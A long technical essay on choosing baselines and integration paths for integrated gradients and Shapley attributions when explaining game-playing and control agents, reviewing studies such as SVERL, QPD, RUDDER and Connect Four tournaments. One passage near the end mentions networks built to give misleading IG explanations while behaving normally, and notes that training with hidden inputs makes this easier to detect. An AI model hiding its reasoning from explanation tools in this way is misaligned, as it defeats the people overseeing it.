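$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(C \cup \{i\}) - f(C)\big]$$

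Here N is the set of all features, C is a set of known features (a coalition) and f(C) is the output when only those are known. The result depends on how one defines f(C). The simplest option is to take the values of the unknown features from a baseline.

IG then differs from the Shapley value only in how it moves from baseline to input: the Shapley value switches features one by one, while IG changes them all together along a straight line. The two methods agree exactly for the lander's height and speed, but not in general. For F = x₁² × x₂, with input (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second feature is switched, and each feature is second in one of the two possible orders. IG gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂.

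Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, regard the straight line from baseline to input as a shortcut that can give individual features inaccurate attributions. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, creates many baselines by copying random selections of the input's features into a default baseline. It computes IG from each one and averages the results. Because these baselines already contain part of the input, the attributions no longer sum to the output at the input minus the output at the default baseline. The method is intended to measure only the features' relative importance.

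The published algorithm also doesn't seem to match the Shapley weights. With four features, it would copy 0 or 3 of them three times as often as 1 or 2, but the Shapley value gives all four coalition sizes equal total weight.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in GridWorld, a simple maze, where its ranking was closer to the true Shapley ranking than those from zero, mean or random baselines. However, the players in this test were the agent's moves, and the network had learned to predict the reward from a set of moves. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method explains a policy through the features of a state. On 500 photographs, removing the pixels that the method ranked highest had about the same effect as removing those ranked highest using zero or mean baselines.

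### How SVERL treats unknown features

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, developed a version for agents called SVERL. They reject a fixed placeholder for unknown features, since an agent has no reason to read it as "unknown" unless it trained with hidden information. Instead, they average the policy over the states that the agent actually visits and that share the known features:

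$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s', a)$$

Here π(s′, a) is the probability of action a in state s′, and p^π(s′ | s_C) is how often the agent is in s′ when the features in C have their current values. A simpler alternative is to draw the unknown features from any visited state, even if that state doesn't match the known ones. That can create impossible combinations, such as a lander in mid-air with its legs on the ground.

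The two approaches can disagree about which features matter. In the paper's example, a car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. It meets only two signs, "right, 10 miles" and then "left, 2 miles". Suppose its policy uses only the direction. With matching states, the distance is enough to predict the car's turn, so at the first sign each feature receives +0.25 for the right turn. With unmatched states, direction receives the full +0.5 and distance receives nothing.

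Expected gradients also assigns zero attribution to distance, because the slope with respect to an unused feature is zero. It is therefore better suited to showing what the network uses. SVERL's matched states show what information is associated with the agent's choices, including information the network may not use. Beechey and colleagues argue that trained networks rarely leave a feature completely unused, which makes the distinction less sharp in practice.

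They also prove that a feature's contributions to an action's probability average to zero over all the states the policy visits. The same holds for expected gradients when D consists of the current policy's states. Swapping the input and the baseline reverses the line between them and flips the sign of every attribution, so the attributions cancel across all pairs of states. A ranking of features by their mean attribution over the agent's whole experience therefore reflects only noise.

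### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

SVERL separates three things one might explain about an agent. Behaviour is the probability of an action. A prediction is an estimate of future reward, such as a value network's output. An outcome is the reward the agent can actually expect. SVERL measures a feature's effect on outcomes using a hypothetical agent that doesn't know the feature whenever it visits the current state, but has full information everywhere else.

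At the car's first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The sign affects the car's behaviour but not its outcome, so both features get zero attribution for the outcome. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected return is 9 with the sign and 4 with a random turn, and the difference of 5 is split equally between the two features.

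A noughts and crosses example shows why this matters when applying IG to a value function. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every state it reaches has a value of zero. In one position, the opponent is about to complete a line. Attributions for the prediction are zero for all nine squares, because no square helps to predict a result that never changes. Attributions for the outcome are highest for the opponent's two marks, which determine where the agent must block.

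An accurate value network would have the same problem with expected gradients. If all the baselines come from this agent's games, the value is zero at the current position and at every baseline, so the attributions sum to zero. The difference between the scores for blocking and for another move is a better target for explaining the block, but it explains only the agent's behaviour. Neither IG nor expected gradients can explain the outcome directly, because it depends on what happens in the game and is not an output of the network.

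SVERL's wider scope requires a lot of computation, because an exact explanation involves every subset of features and an average over all states. A 4×4 version of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, was close to the limit of what Beechey and colleagues could compute exactly. Beechey and Şimşek replace the exact calculation with trained networks. One predicts the policy's average output from a partly hidden state, and another predicts the Shapley values themselves. In theory these can reach the exact values, but only for states that the policy visits. Expected gradients needs only the agent's network and a set of recorded states, with no extra training.

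## Impossible states along the path, and paths that follow the game

A baseline drawn from recorded states is always a real state, but integrated gradients also evaluates the network at points between the baseline and the input. The straight line between two real states usually passes through inputs that no game produces.

Suppose the baseline is a chess position with a white knight on g1 and the input is the same position with that knight on f3. Halfway along the line, the knight plane holds 0.5 on both squares, so the network receives half a knight on each. If the input is an endgame and the baseline is the opening position, every captured piece and every lost castling right is half present at the midpoint. The path is even stranger when categories are encoded as numbers. In Minigrid, the line from an empty tile (code 1) to lava (code 9) crosses the codes for walls, doors, keys and the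 goal.

IG needs a continuous path, so on any path a flag that is 1 in the baseline and 0 in the input has to take every value in between. But the user can hold the other features fixed while the flag changes. By completeness, the flag's attribution over that stretch then equals the whole change in output, whatever the network does at the fractional values. Running the network at each end of the stretch and subtracting the outputs gives the same number without any gradients. The fractional values are therefore harmless if each flag changes alone between two states that can both occur.

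### Inspecting the output along the line

Checking a path also needs no gradients. One runs the network at about 50 evenly spaced points between baseline and input and plots the output against α. The patterns to look for are outputs outside the range seen in ordinary play, a spike or dip, and a large change within a narrow stretch of the line. For a policy, it helps to plot every action's probability, because an action that is unlikely at both ends may be the most likely in the middle. Decoding a few of the inputs where these patterns appear usually shows which features are responsible.

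Kim and colleagues plotted such a curve for a photograph of a retriever and found spikes in the classifier's probability along the straight line. A spike adds nothing to the total attribution, because the output rises and then falls by the same amount. It can still distort the attributions of individual features, because integrated gradients can attribute the rise to one feature and the fall to another.

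A path can be harmful even if the curve is smooth. The table covers the straight line from the landed state to the lander at (0.5, 0.5, 0), using the earlier value functions V and V′, which differ only in impossible states.

| α | Height, speed, contact | V | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.25 | 0.125, 0.125, 0.75 | 95.9 | 101.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 83.8 | 91.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 73.4 | 79.1 |
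| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 65 | 65 |

Both curves fall steadily and V′ doesn't look suspicious, but height's attribution is −12.5 under V and +2.5 under V′. Checking the inputs is more informative here than checking the outputs, because a lander in mid-air with half a leg contact is obviously impossible. For longer state vectors, one can normalise the features and then measure the distance from each point on the line to the nearest recorded state.

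### Using the played episode as the path

Another possible path is the sequence of states that the agent actually went through in the game. *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced QPD, a training method based on this idea. QPD is designed for teams of agents that receive one shared reward, where training requires an estimate of how much each agent contributed. During training, a central network called the critic estimates the team's Q-value from all the agents' observations and actions. QPD uses IG to divide that Q-value among the agents, then trains each agent's own network to predict its share.

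Researchers use a straight line for images because nobody knows how a picture's pixels actually change from baseline to input. In an episode, the changes are recorded, so the QPD paper rejects a straight line to zero. QPD instead uses the episode's final state as the baseline and follows the recorded steps back to the current state.

Write x_k for all the observations and actions at step k, and T for the final step. The attribution to feature j at step t is

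$$\mathrm{PathIG}_j(x_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}(x_{k,j}-x_{k+1,j})\int_0^1\frac{\partial Q\big(x_{k+1}+\alpha(x_k-x_{k+1})\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

Each term is ordinary IG between two neighbouring steps, with the later step as the baseline. An agent's share is the sum of the attributions to its own observation and action features. QPD approximated each integral with five points.

Completeness follows because each segment is complete and the values in the middle cancel:

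$$\sum_j \mathrm{PathIG}_j(x_t)=\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\big[Q(x_k)-Q(x_{k+1})\big]=Q(x_t)-Q(x_T)$$

The paper then sets Q(x_T) to zero, since no action follows the final state, and concludes that the agents' shares add up to the whole Q-value.

That last step is true of the ideal Q-function, but a trained network may output a different value for a final state. The critic also takes an action as input, so "no action" has to be encoded somehow. If the code uses a row of zeros, those entries again have an untested zero baseline. It is safer to run the network on x_T and report the total as Q(x_t) − Q(x_T).

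Anyone using a final state as a baseline should also check how the episode ended. A skilled CartPole agent usually reaches the 500-step limit with the pole still upright, and its network may correctly give that state a high value. Some training code restarts the environment automatically and returns the new episode's first observation, so the last recorded observation may belong to the next episode.

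The path still contains fractional values, although each segment is short. A leg flag that flips between two steps passes through 0.5, and a one-hot action passes through a mixture of two actions. If a board game's encoding takes the viewpoint of the player to move, as PettingZoo's Go does, the planes for "my stones" and "your stones" swap after every move. Halfway between consecutive positions, every stone then belongs half to each player. Using only the positions where the same player is to move avoids the swap.

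### What the StarCraft results show

QPD's experiments used small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in AI. The main comparison was with QMIX, which combines the agents' Q-values into a team value so that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. The table gives the median percentage of battles won. QPD's figures come from 12 training runs per map.

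| Units on each side | QMIX | QPD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 100 | 95 |
| 8 Marines | 100 | 94 |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 100 | 95 |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots (3s5z) | 16 | 85 |
| The same plus 1 Colossus | 89 | 92 |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 0 | 8 |

QMIX was slightly ahead on the three easiest maps. On 3s5z, QPD won 85% of games and QMIX won 16%, while the three other methods had medians of zero. QPD's Zealots, which fight at close range, had learned to go round the enemy's Zealots and attack the Stalkers behind them. The researchers took the QMIX figures from the benchmark's own report because their own implementation of QMIX scored lower.

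The results do not show that the terminal baseline or the played path caused the gain. The experiments varied the critic's design and the number of integration points, but none tested QPD with a zero baseline or a straight-line path. Training was unstable with very few points, while 5 did about as well as 10 or 25. This suggests that accurate attributions mattered, but not that QPD's path worked better than another would have. The critic's new design, with a separate channel for each type of unit, may also account for part of the gain.

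### Did RUDDER use a zero baseline?

QPD's paper contrasts its method with *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which had also used IG in reinforcement learning. RUDDER addresses rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. It trains a network to predict an episode's total reward, then moves the reward back to the steps that contributed most to the prediction. According to QPD's paper, RUDDER used the zero vector as the baseline for every state and a straight line as the path, and so ignored the real transitions.

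The first half of the charge is correct for RUDDER's Atari experiments. The 2018 text divides F(x) − F(0) among the time steps and spreads the remaining F(0) evenly over the episode. However, RUDDER offered IG as one of several options, and a smaller experiment in the paper used a different attribution method.

The charge that RUDDER ignored the transitions is less fair, because the input x was a sequence of up to 500 steps at a time and the network did see the transitions. The straight-line path scaled the whole sequence up from zero at once. Most of the visual input also consisted of, or at least included, differences between consecutive frames. Zero is a reasonable neutral value for these differences because it means that nothing moved. But RUDDER also included the current frame to make static objects visible, and a current frame of all zeros is still a black picture.

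The path caused numerical trouble. Arjona-Medina and colleagues used 500 integration points and still saw strong artefacts at the end of long episodes, so they set the attributions of the last ten steps to zero. They also discarded an episode's attributions if their sum differed from F(x) − F(0) by more than 20%. The method still worked well as a training signal. In Bowling, where the reward comes more than 200 frames after the first relevant action, the agent scored 108.55 after 12 million frames. The best of the other agents listed scored 77.3 after 200 million frames. A questionable baseline can evidently produce useful training rewards, although that doesn't make each attribution a good explanation.

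### The lander along its own descent

The lander example shows how much the path alone can change the attributions. The baseline is again the landed state (0, 0, 1), and the input is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the craft braked early and the recording also contains (0.25, 0.1, 0), the path has two segments.

From the landed state to (0.25, 0.1, 0), h = 0.25α, v = 0.1α and c = 1 − α:

$$h:\ 0.25\int_0^1(-40+6\alpha)\,d\alpha=-9.25,\qquad v:\ 0.1\int_0^1-60(1-0.25\alpha)\,d\alpha=-5.25,\qquad c:\ -10$$

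From there to the current state, h = 0.25 + 0.25α and v = 0.1 + 0.4α, while c stays at 0:

$$h:\ 0.25\int_0^1(-34+24\alpha)\,d\alpha=-5.5,\qquad v:\ 0.4\int_0^1-60(0.75-0.25\alpha)\,d\alpha=-15$$

Adding the segments gives −14.75 for height, −20.25 for speed and −10 for contact. The table compares these totals with those for the straight line and for two other ways the same descent could have ended.

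| What happened after the current state | Height | Speed | Contact | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored: straight line from the landed state | −12.5 | −22.5 | −10 | −45 |
| Early braking, through (0.25, 0.1, 0) | −14.75 | −20.25 | −10 | −45 |
| Late braking, through (0.25, 0.4, 0) | −10.25 | −24.75 | −10 | −45 |
| Crash at full speed, (0, 1, 0) | +2.5 | +22.5 | 0 | +25 |

Early braking shifts negative attribution from speed to height because the craft then descends most of the remaining height at low speed, where height lowers this value function more. Contact's attribution stays at −10 because contact doesn't interact with the other two features.

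The played path only partly solves the problem of impossible states. Under V′, the early-braking path gives height −7.25 and contact −17.5, about halfway between the straight-line attributions and those under V, because its first segment still lifts the craft off the pad while the leg flag fades out. Adding the moment just before touchdown, (0, 0, 0), fixes this. The flag then changes alone at pad height, and V′ gives exactly the same attributions as V. Recording every step around an event such as a landing or a capture is therefore worthwhile, even if the rest of the episode is sampled less often.

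### What a played path explains

The Q-values along an episode constrain what this kind of explanation can contain. If the critic is accurate and the game has no randomness, then following the policy gives Q(x_k) = r_k + γQ(x_{k+1}), where r_k is the reward at step k and γ is the discount factor. The attributions for one segment therefore sum to

$$Q(x_k)-Q(x_{k+1})=r_k-(1-\gamma)\,Q(x_{k+1})$$

QPD used γ = 0.99. If the next Q-value is 50 and no reward arrives, the segment's attributions sum to −0.5. If a reward of 10 arrives, they sum to 9.5. The explanation is thus close to a list of future rewards, each divided among the features that changed when it arrived. A wall that protects the agent for the rest of the episode gets no attribution because it doesn't change.

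The explanation also depends on events after the decision. All four rows in the lander table describe the same state and the same network, yet height and speed both look helpful in the last row because the craft later crashed. The agent could not have acted on that information. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note a related problem in training: rewards redistributed with IG depend on the future, so they can vary even more than the original rewards. Hindsight is still useful for assigning credit after a game, but it is a poor basis for explaining why the agent chose an action at the time.

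There are two ways to keep the recorded path but remove the hindsight. The first follows the episode forwards from its first observation to the current state, which shows how each change so far affected the output. This depends on the history, so two routes to the same position can still receive different explanations. The second simulates many continuations from the current state and averages the results, using a sample of futures instead of the one that happened. Finding only which moment mattered doesn't require a path. It is enough to take the difference between the value estimates at consecutive steps and add back any reward collected in between.

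### Paths that follow the network's predictions

Other methods look for a better path without a recorded episode. Martino and Tschiatschek describe two of them in their survey. Manifold Integrated Gradients uses a second, generative network to keep the path close to realistic data. One version of Geodesic Integrated Gradients searches for a shortest path through a graph of neighbouring points. For an agent, this graph could be built from recorded game states. The path's segments would be short, and the path would not depend on what happened after the current state.

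In FRInGe, their own method, the network's predictions determine the path as well as the baseline. The square roots of a set of probabilities always lie on a sphere, because the probabilities sum to 1. FRInGe draws the shortest arc on that sphere from the current prediction p to q, in which all classes are equally likely. If θ is the angle between them, the target at fraction α of the way is

$$\sqrt{p(\alpha)}=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p}+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q}$$

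For a policy that gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the halfway target is about 0.72 and 0.28. At each step, FRInGe limits how much both the prediction and the input can change, and it penalises rough, speckled images. It then adds up the gradients of the chosen class's score along the resulting path.

On ImageNet photographs, FRInGe did best on a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence. It scored 0.597 on the classifier ResNet-18, against 0.443 for plain IG, and beat ten existing methods on five of six classifiers. On the ordinary insertion test it scored 0.492, while a method whose path gradually blurs the image scored 0.563. That test also blurs images, which may favour the blurring method. Plain IG was less sensitive than FRInGe to small changes in the input on four of the six classifiers.

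A more basic limitation for agents is that the method doesn't require the intermediate inputs to be legal states. A smooth path through predictions can still include a chess position with half a knight, and the penalty that keeps photographs smooth makes no sense for a list of values such as height and leg contact. Martino and Tschiatschek say that data other than images would need its own penalties and separate tests.

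### Should one trust completeness and straight lines?

A post on the forum LessWrong in May 2024, Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, set out a case for the straight line and drew objections. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to measure how strongly features in one hidden layer of a network affect those in the next. Its argument starts from four requirements:

- Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
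- The attributions add up to the output (completeness).
- A feature that the output doesn't depend on gets zero.
- The attributions for a weighted sum of outputs are the weighted sum of their attributions.

According to the post, these requirements leave only path methods and weighted averages of them. A fifth requirement singles out the straight line. If one rotates the coordinates so that the baseline and the activations differ along only one axis, that axis should get all the credit. A curved path leaves that axis and can give credit to directions in which the endpoints don't differ.

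This argument works well for hidden layers, whose coordinates often have no special meaning, but it is much weaker for an agent's state vector. Height and leg contact are separate facts about the lander, and nobody needs an explanation in terms of a rotated mixture of the two. The uniqueness results of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also favour plain IG, but such axioms don't depend on which inputs a game can produce.

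The main objection in the comments was to completeness itself. One commenter saw no reason to care about the network's slope at the baseline, and thought people should give up on completeness because no sensible method could deliver it. A respondent argued, without much confidence, that attributions without a fixed total are hardly attributions at all, and pointed out that the title calls IG only "decent". Apollo Research also admitted that it had no principled way to choose the baseline.

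Another commenter asked why one wouldn't just replace a feature with its baseline value and measure the change in output. That takes less computation for a single feature, but IG is more efficient for many features at once. With 1,000 features in each of two layers, testing every pair separately takes a million runs, while IG with ten points takes about 10,000 gradient computations.

The sceptic is right that completeness is little evidence that the split is meaningful, since it holds for every path in the lander table and for both V and V′. Replacing the straight line with Shapley values, which are also complete but switch features fully on or off, would not help. For V′, the Shapley calculation includes a lander at half height with its legs on the ground, and it moves the same 15 points from contact to height.

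Completeness is still useful for checking the arithmetic and for fixing the total to be divided among the inputs. The division is trustworthy to the extent that it stays the same when the path changes. For V, contact receives −10 on all three paths from the landed state, and speed always receives a larger negative attribution than height. Height's share ranges from −10.25 to −14.75, so quoting −12.5 without naming the path would suggest more precision than the calculation supports.

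## Giving the agent a real way to represent missing information

Most of the baselines so far describe particular situations, because few agents learn an input that means "unknown". The remaining option is to teach the agent such an input by hiding features at random during training. The network then learns what to output without them, and an input with every feature hidden can serve as the baseline.

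Hiding a feature usually requires an extra input. In the lander task, a height of zero already means "at the pad", so the code needs a flag that is 1 when the height is known and 0 when it is hidden. To hide the height, the code sets both numbers to zero. Giving each feature a flag also reduces another problem, which is that IG gives no credit to an input that equals its baseline value. A lander that has stopped in mid-air has a speed of zero, as in the all-hidden baseline, but its speed flag is 1 rather than 0, so speed can still receive credit through the flag.

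### Hiding colours in Connect Four

Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Connect Four, in which two players drop pieces into a seven-column, six-row grid and try to line up four. Their network received three planes, one each for red pieces, blue pieces and open squares.

| Square | Red plane | Blue plane | Open plane |
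|---|---|---|---|
| Red piece | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue piece | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Piece of hidden colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open square | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The open plane distinguishes a piece of unknown colour from an empty square when some colours are hidden, and is redundant when all of them are visible. The researchers hid only colours because an agent can still choose a legal move if its input shows which squares are occupied.

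The agents learned by playing against themselves. On every turn, the code drew a random share between zero and a fixed maximum, then hid the colours of that share of the pieces, rounded down. With 20 pieces on the board and a share of 0.3, it hid the colours of six pieces. One agent always saw every colour, while PI-50 trained with up to half of the colours hidden, and PI-100 with up to all of them.

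Hiding colours made the agents weaker. The table shows how often each agent beat a search program that simulated 500, 1,000 or 2,000 games, and how many of the 41 moves the agent matched in one game between perfect players.

| Agent | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Perfect moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 97.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 39 |
| PI-50 | 79.3% | 66.0% | 49.7% | 39 |
| PI-100 | 68.4% | 46.9% | 32.8% | 29 |

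PI-50 still played well enough that the researchers could not beat it. It played steadily worse as they hid more colours at random, so an attribution method that picked out the useful colours ought to help it win.

### The tournament between attribution methods

Wäldchen and colleagues turned this into a contest. Each team used PI-50 as its player and one attribution method to decide which colours the player would see. A turn had four steps:

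1. PI-50 looked at the full board and found its most probable move.
2. The attribution method explained that move's probability, and the code added up the absolute attributions in the red and blue planes for each piece.
3. The code revealed the colours of the highest-scoring half of the pieces and hid the rest.
4. PI-50 chose its actual move from this partly hidden board.

The researchers tested seven methods, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Guided Backprop, LRP and DeepTaylor pass scores backwards through the network using modified rules. DeepShap also passes scores backwards, but does so by comparing each layer with reference values. The Frank-Wolfe method searches directly for a small set of colours that preserves the move's probability. The two controls were a random choice of colours and a player who saw the whole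 board.

The experiment did not include IG, so IG has no rank or winning margin in it. The paper mentions IG only as one of several methods that other researchers had manipulated.

Each pair of teams played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. Wäldchen and colleagues reported these win rates:

| Method choosing the colours | Against random choice | Against plain gradient | Against the full board |
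|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShap | 87.1% | 57.3% | 26.3% |
| Guided Backprop | 86.1% | 57.9% | 25.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 84.8% | 58.7% | 29.4% |
| Plain gradient | 81.9% | – | 21.7% |
| LRP | 81.0% | 48.7% | 16.7% |
| DeepTaylor | 80.5% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| SmoothGrad | 67.6% | 31.4% | 11.3% |

DeepShap, Guided Backprop and Frank-Wolfe were practically tied in head-to-head games. The standard deviations were about 1 to 3 percentage points, so their lead over the plain gradient is probably real.

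### Which baseline this encoding calls for

An all-zero input would still be a poor baseline for these agents. It has no open squares, so it describes a full board on which every piece's colour is hidden. The game is over once the board is full, so the agent never has to choose a move from that position.

A baseline that fits the encoding keeps the open plane of the current position and sets only the two colour planes to zero. The open plane is then the same in the input and the baseline, so it gets no attribution, and the whole difference in the agent's output is attributed to the colour planes.

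PI-50 never trained with more than half of the colours hidden, so this baseline is off-distribution for it. PI-100 did train on such boards, but its policy became essentially random in many positions once more than half of the colours were hidden. The researchers suggest that no move is clearly right when so little is known, and that training gave the agent too little incentive to spread its probabilities evenly. A move's probability at the baseline could then be an accident of training. Training therefore has to include hidden inputs and also use an objective that defines a sensible output for them.

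A value function may suit this better, because "about a 50% chance of winning" is a sensible estimate for a board with no visible colours. Wäldchen and colleagues propose Q-learning for this reason but did not test it. For PI-50, one could instead average IG over many baselines that each hide a random half of the colours, which keeps every baseline within the range PI-50 trained on.

IG's path from the baseline to the input is also a problem, because it fades colours in gradually, while the agents only saw them fully visible or fully hidden. The Frank-Wolfe method also uses partly visible colours during its search. These almost always led PI-50 to the right move, but rounding them to fully visible or hidden sometimes led to a different one. Training with colours scaled by random fractions might help IG, though nobody tried it in this study.

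Shapley values avoid fractions by revealing colours one at a time. Wäldchen and colleagues estimated them from about 26,500 samples, which kept the error within 0.01 with 99% probability. They checked the results on 500 boards where the agent was about to win, treating the three pieces that the winning move would complete as the correct answer. When sampling hid at most half of the colours, at least two of the three top-ranked pieces were correct on at least 75% of the boards. Allowing more hidden colours made the results worse. DeepShap, Guided Backprop, LRP and the plain gradient all did much better than Shapley sampling on this test, despite their weaker theoretical basis.

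### What the experiment says about baselines

The tournament compared attribution methods but did not run any of them with two different baselines, so it provides no direct evidence that IG works better with hidden colours than with zeros. It does show that an agent can learn to play reasonably well with missing information, and that the agent's output for a mostly hidden board can still be meaningless.

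A method can also do well in the tournament without finding the reasons for a move. Frank-Wolfe tied for first place but did worse than Shapley sampling at finding the pieces in the winning line. It often chose pieces that indicated the right move for another reason. The tournament also ignored the signs of the attributions, so a piece that counted against the move could rank as highly as one that supported it.

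Training with hidden features also makes manipulated IG explanations easier to detect. Researchers have built networks that behave normally on real inputs but give misleading IG explanations, by changing the networks' outputs on inputs that never occur. The earlier lander functions V and V′ are a harmless example of two functions that differ in this way. If hidden inputs are part of the agent's normal task, changing its outputs on them risks changing its measured performance.

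### Why removing one piece can change the whole position

Most studies of board games leave the agent as it is and remove pieces from the board. This gives the agent a different position, in which a line may have opened or a defender may be gone, instead of hiding information about the original position.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) includes an example of how large the effect can be. White, to move, has rooks on e3 and e4, and Black has a queen. The table gives White's chance of winning, according to a chess engine, for every combination of these pieces.

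| White's rooks | Without Black's queen | With Black's queen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.7% |
| e3 only | 98% | 28.3% |
| e4 only | 98.3% | 27.7% |
| Both | 99.7% | 50% |

Adding the rook on e4 raises White's chance by 48.3 points when only the kings are on the board, but by just 1.7 points when the other rook is also there and the queen is not. In the actual position, removing it lowers White's chance by 21.7 points. The rook's contribution depends on which other pieces are on the board. Shapley values average each piece's contributions across these boards, giving about +28 points to each rook and −56 to the queen.

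Spinnato never removes the kings, so the starting point is a board with only two kings, which engines score as a draw. This is a clearer reference than an empty board. But the game ends once only the kings are left, so anyone using this board as an IG baseline should check what the network outputs for it.

Other removals can also make a position illegal, for example by exposing a king to check when it is the opponent's turn. Spinnato then switches the side to move and, if that fails, scores the position as a draw. Both repairs affect the attributions, because having the move can decide a game and an artificial draw score doesn't measure the missing piece's contribution. The method is also slow. Evaluating as many as 10,000 altered boards at 0.1 seconds each can take up to about 17 minutes per position.

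### Removing pieces to explain a move

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA, which explains a particular move in chess or Go by removing one piece at a time. Neither the chess agent nor the Go agent had trained with missing pieces.

In their main chess example, White's best move is to put a bishop on b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in this, but removing it lowers the value of nearly every move. Earlier methods therefore marked the queen as important. SARFA applies the softmax to the Q-values, which cancels a change shared by all the moves. It then combines two numbers:

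$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here Δp is how much the chosen move's probability falls when the piece is removed. D_KL measures how much the other moves' probabilities change relative to each other. A piece scores highly if removing it lowers the chosen move's probability substantially but leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. With Δp = 0.4, the score is 0.57 if those relative probabilities don't change and 0.31 if D_KL is 3.

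SARFA compares only moves that are legal both before and after a piece is removed. As written, the formula cannot score the bishop, since removing it also removes the move to b6. Kings are also a problem because they can't be removed. Go is easier because removing a stone leaves a possible board, although that stone may have been keeping a whole group alive.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 skilled players. The players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% without a map, and 41% and 25% with maps from two earlier methods. SARFA's maps clearly helped people find good moves, but this doesn't establish that they show how the agent found them, because the scores in the maps still depend on the agent's outputs for positions with a piece missing.

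### IG in the Breakthrough study

A 2021 study by Pálsson and Björnsson, reprinted in Pálsson's *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), included IG. It used the game Breakthrough, in which each player tries to get one piece across the board. The network's three input planes encoded the pieces of the player to move, the opponent's pieces, and whose turn it was (all ones for White, all zeros for Black).

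Most of the methods that needed a baseline, presumably including IG, used all zeros, which in this encoding represents an empty board with Black to move. This position cannot occur, because a player loses when their last piece is captured and the opponent still has pieces. The baseline is also asymmetric between the colours. The turn plane can receive some of the attribution only when White is to move, because it then changes from zeros to ones along the path, whereas it stays at zero when Black is to move.

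Removing a single piece is much less strange here because the result looks like the board after a capture, which the network saw many times in training. The researchers tested the methods this way on 10,000 positions. They removed the piece that each method ranked highest or lowest for the player to move, then had the agent play on. The table shows that player's win rate in positions the network had rated as even.

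| Method | Highest-ranked piece removed | Lowest-ranked piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 51% | 51% |
| Removing pieces one at a time | 31% | 46% |
| LIME (a simple model fitted to altered boards) | 34% | 55% |
| DeepLIFT | 35% | 45% |
| GradientShap | 36% | 54% |
| IG | 38% | 43% |
| Shapley sampling | 38% | 58% |
| Plain gradient | 49% | 52% |

IG was reasonably good at finding an important piece but the worst at finding an unimportant one. The player lost 8 percentage points without the piece IG ranked lowest, but gained 7 without the one Shapley sampling chose. Pálsson suggests that losing a spare piece can help a player avoid zugzwang, where every available move does harm.

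The zero baseline may partly explain IG's weak result, because its path fades out all the pieces together and ends at an impossible board. But the study ran IG only from this baseline, so it cannot separate the effect of the baseline from that of the method.

### What retraining costs

Retraining an agent to handle missing features produces a different agent, so explanations of the new agent may not hold for the original. PI-50 won only about half of its games against the strongest search program, while the agent that always saw every colour won 91%. PI-50 may also have learned to rely on different pieces, because it could never count on seeing any particular colour.

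The approach doesn't suit every task either. In chess, a player needs to know the type and colour of each piece to find legal moves. In images, hiding random pixels removes little information because a network can often predict them from their neighbours. Wäldchen and colleagues recommend their set-up mainly for evaluating attribution methods. Retraining makes more sense for an agent that will have to handle missing information anyway, such as a robot whose sensors sometimes fail.

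Someone who cannot retrain the agent they need to explain can train a copy instead. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, train a second chess network to reproduce the original's move probabilities, together with a module that decides which pieces the second network receives as input. A penalty encourages the module to show as few pieces as possible. The copy cannot use a piece that the module has hidden, which is a stronger guarantee than an attribution gives.

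The guarantee applies only to the copy, which may reach the same moves in a different way. A stronger penalty also usually makes the copy less accurate. A hidden piece looks the same as an empty square, because the piece planes have no separate code for "unknown". And since the module sees the whole board, its choice of which pieces to show could reveal something about the hidden ones. Beechey and Şimşek's trained networks also leave the agent unchanged, but the explanations are only as good as those networks' predictions.

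## Testing and reporting the choice of baseline

Four checks catch most bad baselines. Three need only the network and some recorded states. The fourth needs the simulator and is the only one that compares the explanation with the agent's behavior.

### Run the network on the baseline

The user can run the trained agent for many episodes, record the network's output in every state, and see where the baseline's output falls in that range. If it lies outside the range, the baseline is probably off-distribution. If it lies near one end, the explanation will compare every state with one of the best or worst, as with the all-zero lander, which has a value of 100. This is a problem only if the user wanted a neutral comparison. For a policy, the user can run the same check on the difference between two actions' scores.

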